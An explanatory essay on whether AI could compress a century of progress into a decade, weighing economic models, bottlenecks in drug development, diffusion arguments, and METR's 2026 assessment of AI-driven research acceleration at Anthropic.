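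The two cases should look different in economic statistics. As computers replace workers, productivity growth should speed up, the share of income going to the owners of capital should rise towards 100%, and the prices of capital goods should fall faster and faster. Futurism, a technology news site, reports that only two of Nordhaus's seven indicators pointed towards a singularity in the 2015 version. Productivity growth was slowing. Extrapolating the trends that were compatible with a singularity put it about a century or more away.

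These results are good evidence that computers had not been replacing human labour on a large scale. They count against the idea that steady improvements in ordinary information technology will eventually cause explosive growth by themselves. They are much weaker evidence about AI that can do research, because Nordhaus's data predate such systems.

His indicators would also give little warning if AI research grew as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. Suppose AI did a thousandth as much research as humans and its contribution grew 25-fold a year. After one year it would equal 2.5% of human research, too little to show up in productivity statistics. After two years it would equal about 63%, and after three years about 16 times as much as human research. Even if it grew only fivefold a year, it would match human research in a little over four years, and the resulting inventions would take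 longer still to raise measured productivity.

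## Steps that AI may not be able to hurry

Growth models treat research as a quantity of effort, so enough extra effort can always make up for harder problems. But real projects also have steps that take a fixed time no matter how many researchers work on them, such as waiting for cells to grow or for patients to recover. If such steps take 10% of a project's time, the project can go at most ten times faster, even if everything else becomes instantaneous.

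The general formula is

speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s),

where f is the fixed share of the time and s is how many times faster the rest becomes. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law and use it for programs that only partly benefit from extra processors. If f is 10% and s is 20, the speed-up is 1/(0.1 + 0.045), or about 6.9. Raising s to 100 gets it only to 9.2. For a tenfold speed-up with s at 20, the fixed share could be no more than about 5%.

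Steps that AI cannot shorten limit how fast one project can go from start to finish, but not how many projects can run at once. If laboratories started ten times as many projects of the same length, ten times as many would eventually finish each year, though the fixed steps would delay the increase. Fixed steps matter much more when each invention has to wait for the one before. Ten inventions in a row, at ten years each, take a century. If three of every ten years are fixed, the same sequence takes at least thirty years, even if AI does everything else instantly.

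### A new drug, phase by phase

The table shows how long a typical new drug takes to develop. The clinical figures are averages for 2011–2020 from the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an American trade group. The laboratory figure comes from a 2010 study by Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug company Eli Lilly.

| Stage | Purpose | Years | Share that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal work | Find a target and a promising molecule | 5.5 | – |
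| Phase 1 | Check safety and dose in a small group | 2.3 | 52% |
| Phase 2 | Look for a benefit in up to a few hundred patients | 3.6 | 29% |
| Phase 3 | Confirm the benefit in a larger trial | 3.3 | 58% |
| Regulatory review | Decide whether to allow sale | 1.3 | 91% |

The whole process takes about 16 years, and the laboratory stage, where AI can help most directly, accounts for only a third of that. Making this stage twenty times faster would cut the total to 10.8 years, so the whole process would be 1.5 times as fast. To be ten times as fast, it would have to take 1.6 years, less than half the time phase 2 takes now.

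But companies spend much of the clinical time on things biology doesn't fix, such as recruiting patients, negotiating with hospitals and deciding whether to pay for the next phase. The hard limit is how long doctors must watch patients before a difference appears. The main trial of the Alzheimer's drug lecanemab followed each patient for 18 months. If a similar drug needed three months of observation in phase 1, a year in phase 2 and 18 months in phase 3, plus six months for everything else, it would reach the market in three and a quarter years. That would be about five times faster than now, but only half the speedup needed to fit a century of progress into a decade.

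### Baumol's cost disease and weak links

In the 1960s, the economist William Baumol described a similar limit for whole economies. A Beethoven string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as it did in his day, while factory workers produce far more than they used to. Musicians' wages must roughly keep up with those of other workers, so concerts become more expensive relative to manufactured goods. If people keep buying services such as concerts, nursing and teaching anyway, these services take up a growing share of spending, and the growth of the whole economy slows towards the pace of the sectors that improve most slowly. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

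Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI in 2019. They found that such bottlenecks could hold back growth even as automation spread, but that growth could still explode if AI did all the work of producing both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti (2026) use a similar model with US economic data in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* They call essential tasks "weak links" because the weakest one limits the whole.

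The strength of this effect depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input replaces another. If an input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ% more of it relative to the other. When σ is below 1, they spend a smaller share of their budget on the cheaper input. This seems to have happened with computers. According to Jones and Tonetti, a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of American business income that pays for computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

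To see how much a weak link matters, they imagine that AI becomes infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks now account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)).

The table shows the factor for three values of σ.

| Tasks at which AI becomes infinitely productive | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software (2% of the economy) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
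| All cognitive work (a third) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Nine-tenths of the economy | 2.7 | 10 | 1,000 |

When σ is 0.5, the model is mathematically the same as a project whose steps follow one another, so if a tenth of the economy doesn't improve, output can rise at most tenfold. At the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti prefer, the limit is much tighter. To match the 7.2-fold rise that a century of 2% growth produces, AI would have to become infinitely productive at 99% of the economy if σ is 0.3, but only 48% if σ is 0.75.

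They chose an elasticity of 0.3 based on a review of many studies of how easily machines replace workers, and they cite other estimates from 0.4 to 0.7. They argue that the true value for individual tasks should be lower than these estimates, because firms can also respond to higher wages by automating more tasks. But the estimates come from decades in which no machine could do most office work, so the elasticity could be higher for AI.

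The calculation also assumes that nobody changes jobs. Suppose AI took over all cognitive work, which is about half of all labour by pay, and the displaced workers doubled the workforce in the remaining jobs. With σ at 0.3, output would rise by about 48% instead of 19%. The same assumption explains why the table shows only a tenfold gain for nine-tenths of the economy when σ is 0.5, while Erdil and Besiroglu get a 100-fold jump by letting everyone move into the remaining tasks. Whether a laid-off programmer can quickly become a good nurse or electrician is therefore an important part of the disagreement.

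### How slowly growth might speed up

To estimate how fast machines have taken over work, Jones and Tonetti had ChatGPT's research tool list the essential tasks in an industry and judge the fraction of each task that machines did in different years. They call this measurement "heroic". It suggests that machines did a third of the tasks in American business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. On these figures, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. If machines had kept improving since 1950 but had taken over no more tasks, the United States would have lost 87% of its growth in total factor productivity (TFP).

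These results depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgement. If tasks had moved to machines at only half the estimated rate, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

Jones and Tonetti then simulate future growth with a model in which better machines help produce new ideas, and new ideas improve machines and let them take over more tasks. If AI continues the historical pattern, annual growth rises from 2% to only 2.5% by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth. In a second version, all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry have. Growth then starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nearly reaches 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Extending these growth figures suggests that around 2050 the economy would reach the 22% annual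 growth needed to fit a century of growth into a decade.

So in the model, compression can still happen, but only after machines have taken over nearly all the weak links. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of computers that invert matrices very quickly while people still decide which matrix to invert. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) points out that Jones expects this delay even though he accepts that AI's abilities will keep growing very rapidly.

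The estimated length of the delay is based on data from earlier machines. In *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects automation to come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine, and so predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, traces most of the disagreement between economists and AI researchers to how seriously they take weak links. Data on earlier automation can't settle this disagreement, because a tractor helped only with farm work, whereas an AI system that could learn any job would strengthen many weak links at once. But nobody has shown that AI can do that for physical work, and until it can, the remaining jobs will limit growth much as the model describes.

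### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

The best-known low estimate of AI's effect on productivity comes from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025). He multiplies the share of the economy's tasks that AI will affect by the average cost saving on each. About 20% of tasks are exposed to AI, and he assumes that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those within ten years, which comes to 4.6% of all tasks. AI lowers the cost of these tasks by about 14.4%. The resulting gain in total factor productivity is 0.046 × 0.144, or about 0.66% over the decade.

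This estimate has changed little between versions. The April 2024 draft put the gain at 0.71%, or less than 0.55% after allowing for tasks that are harder for AI to learn, according to Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). Firms would also invest more in response, which Acemoglu estimates would raise the gain in output to between 0.93% and 1.16% over the decade, as quoted in the economics blog Sex, Drugs and Economics (2025).

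The multiplication is sound for small changes, but the inputs are doubtful. The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, and the cost savings come from experiments with early chatbots, which answered questions and drafted text but couldn't do hours of work on their own. If firms automated every exposed task with the same cost savings, the gain would be 2.9%. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel chose different inputs and got 0.7 percentage points a year, about ten times Acemoglu's figure. That would roughly double the TFP growth Gordon reports for 1970–2014.

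More importantly, Acemoglu's 0.66% covers only existing tasks that AI makes cheaper, such as writing a drug company's reports. It leaves out new discoveries, such as a cure for Alzheimer's disease, that would make up a century of progress in a decade. His estimate is therefore good evidence that cheaper office work alone would not transform the economy, but weak evidence about AI that does science.

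### From invention to everyday use

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even discoveries would take effect slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan distinguishes the invention of a method, its application in products and its diffusion, which he divides into early adoption and adaptation. For example, large language models are an invention, and an AI code editor is a product that applies it. People first use the editor to write simple apps, and they and their employers change how they work only later. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* quotes Narayanan and Kapoor's expectation that transformative effects will come "on the timescale of decades".

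Different things slow down each stage. A company has to turn a model into a reliable product, users have to learn what it's good for, and organisations may need new rules or laws. Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology even though the drawbacks of not modernising it are obvious. They also report that almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

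They add that AI often speeds up work that wasn't holding anything back, because earlier software had already made it fast. If AI helps lawyers on both sides of a case draft documents faster, they may produce more of them, so neither side gains. In medicine, approval doesn't guarantee that patients can get a drug. The United States had an official shortage of the weight-loss drug semaglutide from 2022 until early 2025, because the manufacturer couldn't produce enough.

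Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. An AI system can't change a hospital's procedures or persuade a legislature to act just by improving its own design. But they acknowledge that their thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve self-improvement.

In an essay from May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan still argue that these limits hold, but only for economic effects. A criminal who uses AI for a cyberattack doesn't have to wait for an organisation to adopt it. Jones makes a similar point about weak links, since damage to one can break the whole chain. Harm could therefore speed up before the benefits do.

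Their account is convincing about the order in which the stages must happen, but it doesn't give a number of years for each. They decline to offer scenarios for 2035 or 2045 and say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's view of their thesis. Only data on use can test it, and those data show that people try AI quickly but firms are slow to reorganise.

### Amodei's compressed century

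Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also starts from the limits on AI but reaches a much more optimistic conclusion. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of AI systems that are smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields and work 10 to 100 times faster than people. He then asks what would still limit them.

The limits he lists include the speed of experiments, missing data, the unpredictability of some complex systems, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He compares this to an air force that needs both planes and pilots, where extra pilots don't help once the planes run out. He argues that economists should therefore study the "marginal returns to intelligence", or how much being smarter helps with a given task, with everything else held equal. He expects these limits to matter a lot at first,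 then less as AI finds ways around most of them, for example by designing experiments that need less data.

Dario Amodei predicts that, once powerful AI exists, it would compress the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. According to Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress*, this would include preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers.

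The tenfold figure comes from Amodei's argument about major discoveries such as CRISPR gene editing and the technology behind mRNA vaccines. He thinks there is at most about one of these a year and that together they drive more than half of biological progress. A small number of scientists make them, often more than once, which suggests to him that the discoveries depend on skill rather than luck. Some could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took about 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. He therefore guesses that with many more brilliant researchers, such discoveries could come at least ten times as often.

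The CRISPR example supports him, since scientists had much of the necessary information long before anyone used it. The repeated success of a few people is weaker evidence. A scientist who makes one great discovery usually gets more money, better equipment and the best students, so later successes may not come from skill alone. Even if more geniuses would help, his figure of "ten times" is a judgement for which he offers no calculation.

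Lockwood quotes Amodei as "very skeptical that we can get 100 years in 1 year" but open to 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years, and agrees with him. These views are consistent if the limit is an initial delay, even though 1,000 years in ten also averages 100 years of progress per year. Laboratories need time to build equipment and wait for the first experiments, and after that many projects could finish at about the same time.

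A commenter in *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* objects that AI wouldn't stop at the level of the best humans, so Amodei should have considered far smarter systems. Amodei addresses this in a footnote, where he says that AI will probably help build better AI, but that factors other than intelligence will eventually limit the effect. In Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024), the economist Tyler Cowen agrees with much of Amodei's essay but expects slower progress, because he thinks human imperfections and existing laws and institutions hold people back more than Amodei thinks.

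### Could the slow steps become faster?

COVID-19 vaccines are the best evidence that institutions can move much faster. Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine on 13 January 2020, about two days after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. American regulators authorised it on 18 December. The previous fastest vaccine, for mumps, took about four years. Companies overlapped trial phases that are normally run one after another. Governments paid for factories before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, and regulators examined results as they arrived.

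This shows that people can remove years of delay from drug development when they want to, even without powerful AI. It also illustrates the serial limit, because an AI that designed the vaccine instantly would have saved two days out of eleven months. The vaccines had unusual advantages, though. Researchers had spent years studying related coronaviruses, tens of thousands of people volunteered, and the virus spread so quickly that Pfizer could count 170 cases among about 43,000 volunteers in less than four months.

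For other diseases, larger trials can also produce results sooner, up to a point. Suppose a trial needs 150 cases of a disease that affects 1% of people each year. Researchers must then observe 15,000 person-years, which could be 5,000 people for three years or 30,000 people for six months. But if a drug takes three years to have an effect, a six-month trial can't detect it, however many volunteers take part. Some side effects also appear only after a drug is in wide use. A rare clotting disorder linked to two COVID-19 vaccines was identified after millions of people had received them.

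Better drugs would shorten trials too. The number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect, so a drug that works twice as well needs only a quarter as many. Amodei relies partly on this, arguing that trials are slow because most new drugs barely work. Better candidates would also fail less often. About 8% of drugs that enter phase 1 eventually reach the market, and if twice as many passed phase 2, the share would rise to about 16% without shortening any trial. The arithmetic is well established, but the idea that AI can find such drugs is mostly an assumption. Designing better molecules wouldn't prevent the many phase 2 failures that happen because scientists misunderstood the disease.

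Simulation could in principle replace some experiments. AI can already predict the shapes of most proteins, and working out just one used to take months or years in the laboratory. Predicting how a drug will affect a whole person over several years is much harder. A model would have to learn this from data on real patients, which take years to collect. Regulators also still require trials in people.

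Robots offer a smaller but more certain benefit. Drug companies have used them for decades to test large numbers of molecules. Robots can also run day and night, and AI could choose each new experiment as soon as the last one finishes, but cells used in the experiments would still grow at their usual speed.

The COVID-19 vaccines also cost more than governments are usually willing to pay. The United States alone spent more than $10 billion developing vaccines and buying them in advance, including candidates that might have failed. Ten times as many promising drugs would need ten times as many trials, volunteers and inspectors, unless each trial became much smaller. AI could do much of the paperwork, but legislators would still have to decide how much risk patients may take and who pays.

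## Measurements of AI speeding up AI research

If AI can speed up research, AI research is a likely place to see the effect first. Its experiments run on computers and much of the work is programming, so it has fewer fixed delays than drug development, although the largest training runs can take months.

The most direct evidence comes from Anthropic, which gave METR access to its internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR's staff saw training records, test scores for unreleased models and forecasts for future ones, and interviewed employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the speedup.

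### Twice the earlier rate

METR's main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI systems) into one score. A single benchmark is a poor yardstick over several years, because early models fail nearly every question and later ones answer nearly all of them. An index avoids this problem by estimating the ability of each model and the difficulty of each question together. In the version that Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses for mathematics tests, a model's chance of answering a question correctly is

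σ(a·(θ − b)),

where θ is the model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the same factor, so an index that rises in a straight line already describes exponential improvement. If the line gets steeper, progress has accelerated in percentage terms.

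Since October 2025, the AECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to METR, quoted in Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Anthropic made as much benchmark progress in the past year as in the two years from October 2023 to October 2025.

This result depends partly on models that outsiders can't test. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October 2026. Anthropic had earlier reported a speedup of 1.7 times in the system card (the technical document published with a new model) for Claude Haiku 5.5. METR got a higher figure because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Based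 on public models alone, one could still argue that progress jumped once, with Claude Mythos, and then returned to its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

METR's staff would not be surprised if the true speedup were close to 1.3 or to 3. This range is wider than the confidence interval, which covers only the statistical error in one index. The index consists of tasks whose answers are easy to check, and AI may be improving more slowly at other work. Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may also have been unusually slow. If a normal pace would have been 20% higher, the same recent progress would be a speedup of only 1.6. On the other hand, METR saw signs that some growth rates had recently risen further, and benchmark gains have sometimes understated how much more useful a model became.

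### How much of the speedup comes from AI

METR is confident that the speedup did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. It attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, but Infobae notes that this figure is very uncertain. If the figure means 80% of the extra pace, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its earlier rate without AI's help, instead of 1.9 times, so AI would be making its progress about 1.6 times as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part when the acceleration began in late 2025.

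Anthropic's employees told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant and that its fully autonomous work contributes little. METR saw some signs that such work would soon matter more. Anthropic's current use of AI is therefore at most an early form of recursive self-improvement, because AI helps to build better AI but people still direct the research.

Outsiders can't check most of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR's staff also disagreed about how to interpret what they saw. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the cuts make METR's work harder to check. But he argued in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) that publishing the causes of the speedup would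 show other companies how to go faster.

METR's judgement is more credible than a company's own claim because METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. But the 1.9 figure is the only part of the case for a doubling that readers can examine in any detail, and they can't check most of the case for AI as the cause.

### Anthropic's own threshold

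Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for AI-driven acceleration, so its own estimates are unusually important. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the policy counts the pace of progress as doubled when one year brings gains that would have taken two at a baseline pace. The baseline takes into account both the pace Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. The threshold also requires that automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

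Anthropic's published estimates stayed below this level until November. The table compares them with METR's.

| Estimate | Speedup over the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public risk report, August 2026 | less than 2 |
| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 system card, September 2026 | at least 1.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 system card | 1.7 |
| METR's November assessment | 1.9 (1.5–2.8) |

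The August report attributed the speedup in 2025 mostly to causes other than AI. METR reviewed both versions and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as quoted in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. METR thought Anthropic might already have crossed its threshold by 15 July, but most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not.

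Anthropic then changed its position within weeks. In the documents for its stock-market listing, it first wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold, and on 10 November it wrote that it had done so. Zinner notes that Anthropic based this conclusion on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. The day before it said it had met the threshold, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 and stated that this model did not seem to meet it. The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

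The policy allows Anthropic to rely on expectations because benchmark scores lag behind research. By the time a new model shows faster progress, the work that produced it is finished. Because the policy allows this, the November decision is weak evidence that a doubling has already happened. Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how large a speedup it expected or when it expected it. McCandlish promised on 5 November that the company would publish its own analysis in the coming weeks, and the filing of 10 November also included a promise of further reports.

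### From twice the progress to ten times the labour

If AI really has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, individual researchers must have sped up by much more. Ajeya Cotra estimates the individual speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). She works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

She starts by treating a model's ability as the product of two things: the computing power used to train it, and the efficiency of the methods. AI researchers call an improvement in efficiency a compute multiplier. A method that gives the same result with half the computing power, for instance, has a multiplier of two. Because the two factors multiply, their growth rates add:

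growth in ability = growth in training compute + growth in efficiency.

Suppose computing power and efficiency each used to contribute one unit of growth a year. To double the total from two units to four without faster growth in computing power, efficiency must contribute three units, so it must improve three times as fast. If efficiency used to contribute twice as much as computing power, it would need to improve only 2.5 times as fast. Cotra considers 2.5 to 3 times reasonable but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because she is unsure how large the speedup is and how much of it comes from AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse use growth rates of 4.5-fold a year for training compute and threefold for methods, and at those rates methods would need to improve about 3.4 times as fast.

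The next step is to ask how much extra labour this takes. Researchers have to test their ideas, and the tests use computing power too. Cotra assumes that labour and computing power for experiments are equally important, so that

pace of efficiency gains ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments).

If computing power for experiments stays on its old trend, doubling the pace of efficiency progress requires four times as much labour, and tripling it requires nine times as much. This is the same as setting λ to 0.5 in the idea-production equation.

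Finally, faster research uses up the easier ideas sooner, while the human workforce grows only about as fast as before, so AI must provide more and more help just to maintain the new pace. Cotra therefore raises her estimate of the labour speedup to perhaps tenfold, though she calls it very uncertain.

She compares a tenfold speedup to every researcher living through ten days for each day that passes outside. This differs from turning each researcher into a team of ten, because ten people have to divide the work and explain it to one another, and they rarely get ten times as much done. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls this kind of speedup "serial labor acceleration". On that definition, a fourfold speedup means that Anthropic would be indifferent between having its AI systems and having technical staff who could do four hours of work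 in every hour.

The table applies Cotra's first two steps to the range of speedups that METR considers possible, on the assumption that training compute and efficiency used to contribute equally.

| Overall progress | Progress in efficiency | Labour speedup required |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times as fast | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 1.5 times as fast | 2 times | 4 times |
| 1.9 times as fast | 2.8 times | 7.8 times |
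| 2 times as fast | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times as fast | 5 times | 25 times |

METR's uncertainty about overall progress therefore implies a tenfold uncertainty about labour. The assumption about experiments matters just as much. Tripling the rate at which efficiency improves would require a 4.3-fold increase in labour if labour's exponent were 0.75 instead of 0.5, but an 81-fold increase if it were 0.25.

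The calculation also assumes that a point on the index always represents the same increase in effective computing power. If Anthropic had become better at training models for the kinds of tasks in the index, scores could have risen faster without such a large increase in labour. The direction of Cotra's argument is convincing, because progress depends partly on computing power and AI gave researchers no extra chips, but her tenfold figure is much less secure.

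### Staff estimates and lines of code

In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model in October estimated that they were on average about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. That was twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Cotra finds the result surprisingly close to her own estimate.

METR treats the polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, but afterwards believed that it had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved a lot since then, but people may not have become better at judging how much the tools help.

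In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) criticized the company for relying on a staff survey with a small sample, coarse questions, and wording that may have influenced the answers. Answers also depend on whether people are asked about speed or value. In a survey of AI's effect on work, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast, but reported only a 1.4 to 2 times increase in the value of their work. For example, someone who uses AI to produce five extra charts in an hour has worked faster, but may not have needed the charts.

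Running Cotra's calculation in reverse shows that even a large error in the staff estimates would have a limited effect on the overall figure. If computing power and efficiency contribute equally, a 12-fold labour speedup implies that overall progress is about 2.2 times as fast. If staff overestimated by a factor of three and the true labour speedup was fourfold, progress would still be 1.5 times as fast. The polls are therefore compatible with METR's estimate, but also with a much smaller speedup.

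Anthropic has published a few measurements that don't depend on people's memories. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. It calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", since AI makes it easy to write more code than a task needs.

Kwa (2026) argues that the eightfold rise still implies that coding tools alone have more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Code is only part of research, so the gain must be smaller than eightfold. If research output is proportional to the cube root of coding output, and other work stays the same, then an eightfold rise in coding doubles research output. But Kwa assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025, which Anthropic's own caveat makes doubtful, and others at METR disagree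 with him.

Anthropic also reported in September that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. This figure measures who does the work, not how fast the company progresses. Claude could lead that share of tasks without any speedup if it worked at the same speed as the people it replaced, and an assistant that led no tasks could still make everyone much faster. Anthropic used its own models to rate the tasks, so the figure also depends on how accurately those models rate their own contribution.

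### An earlier acceleration from reasoning models

AI progress had already sped up once, for a different reason. In April 2026, Epoch AI tested for acceleration in four measures of AI ability: its own capabilities index, METR's estimates of how long a task AI can complete, a set of mathematics tests, and WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch fitted eight types of curve to each measure, from a straight line to a hyperbola. To avoid favoring a curve just for being flexible, it fitted each one to only the earlier data and compared the predictions with the next six months of results. It then added one more data point and repeated the test.

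Three of the four measures showed strong evidence of acceleration. A pair of straight lines performed best on those three, with one line for ordinary models and one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. Reasoning models brought an immediate jump in scores and then improved two to three times as fast as ordinary models. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the data can't show whether growth is hyperbolic or just moved to a steeper straight line.

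WeirdML showed no acceleration. It gives a model only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and AI companies have not been training their models for those conditions. Epoch also had only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect a change reliably. But the difference between the measures suggests that the speedup was strongest in mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers automatically and companies can use those checks in training.

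Epoch's result doesn't show that AI was speeding up research, because people could have invented reasoning models without help from AI. It may also explain part of METR's figure. METR's baseline period began in March 2024, before reasoning models were available, so its average includes some of the older, slower progress. A company that switched to reasoning models during that period would seem to speed up afterwards even if AI did none of the research. METR warns that Anthropic's early growth may have been unusually low, and this could be one reason. The accelerations that Epoch and METR found therefore shouldn't simply be multiplied together.

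The size of the recent speedup still surprised people who follow the subject closely. According to Mowshowitz, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI-safety organisation, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Redwood also thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models were speeding up labour fourfold when the company first suggested such a figure. METR's central estimate is well above Greenblatt's range, although its lowest plausible figure, 1.3, is at the top of that range.

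### Can the feedback sustain itself?

A single doubling of the pace is different from a pace that keeps rising. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss this difference in a July 2026 piece on the economics of recursive self-improvement, listed in METR's *Notes*. The piece discusses a new paper that models whether better AI could speed up AI research enough for the acceleration to sustain itself.

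The idea-production equation shows what this would take. Let A now be the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so a 1% improvement in the software provides 1% more research labour. Replacing S with A gives

g = δ·A^(λ−β).

If λ is larger than β, each improvement makes the next come faster, and growth accelerates on its own. If the two are equal, growth is exponential. If λ is smaller, progress slows even though AI does all the work, because the difficulty of finding ideas grows faster than the AI workforce.

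Cotra's assumption about experiments corresponds to a λ of 0.5 when the supply of chips is fixed. The loop would then sustain itself only if β were below 0.5, that is, if each doubling of efficiency divided the growth rate from a given research effort by less than 1.4. Bloom and colleagues' data imply a β of 2.4 to 3.1 for the US economy, which would be far too high, but nobody knows whether AI software gets harder to improve as quickly as the economy does. Even if the loop could not sustain itself, a growing supply of chips would keep progress going for a while.

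In *Where's the “intelligence explosion”?*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) estimates that the feedback loop of AI improving AI would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone accelerate. If 1 is the strength needed to sustain it, his estimate puts the current loop at 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, a 10% improvement in AI would lead to another 2%, then another 0.4% and so on, for a total of 12.5%. The effect would soon fade unless people kept adding chips and ideas of their own.

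Naam published this in September and also argued that there was no sign of runaway acceleration, though he acknowledged that he could be wrong and that better data were needed. METR's assessment supersedes any claim that AI research shows no acceleration, and it makes it less plausible that AI has only a very weak effect on research. Anthropic's earlier position, that it had not yet reached its threshold, is also out of date, although the company changed it because of what it expects, not because it measured a sustained doubling.

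The November evidence does not refute Naam's main argument about the strength of the loop. If Anthropic has doubled its pace, AI is helping a great deal now, but this doesn't show how much the next improvement will add once the easier ideas are gone. To find out, researchers would need to see whether the pace keeps rising without more staff or chips. METR found no obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop further progress over the next 12 months, but it has little confidence in this finding because its view of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

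Cotra argues that if each speedup leads to another, AI could advance extremely quickly, with large consequences for forecasts of when highly capable systems will arrive. The amount of labour required could prevent this. She calculates that if computing power for experiments grows only at its old rate, each further doubling of the pace of efficiency gains requires four times as much labour, even before accounting for new ideas becoming harder to find. Better AI might supply that labour, but only by improving at an ever faster rate.

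### Benchmark gains and technology as a whole

METR studied only Anthropic, and some of the company's gains could come from adopting methods that competitors had already discovered, which would make Anthropic faster without speeding up the field. Its staff and budget have also grown. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose about 12-fold in a year and that the company has committed $900.9 billion to future purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but so much evidence has been lost that it is hard for outsiders to judge the other advantages that money can buy.

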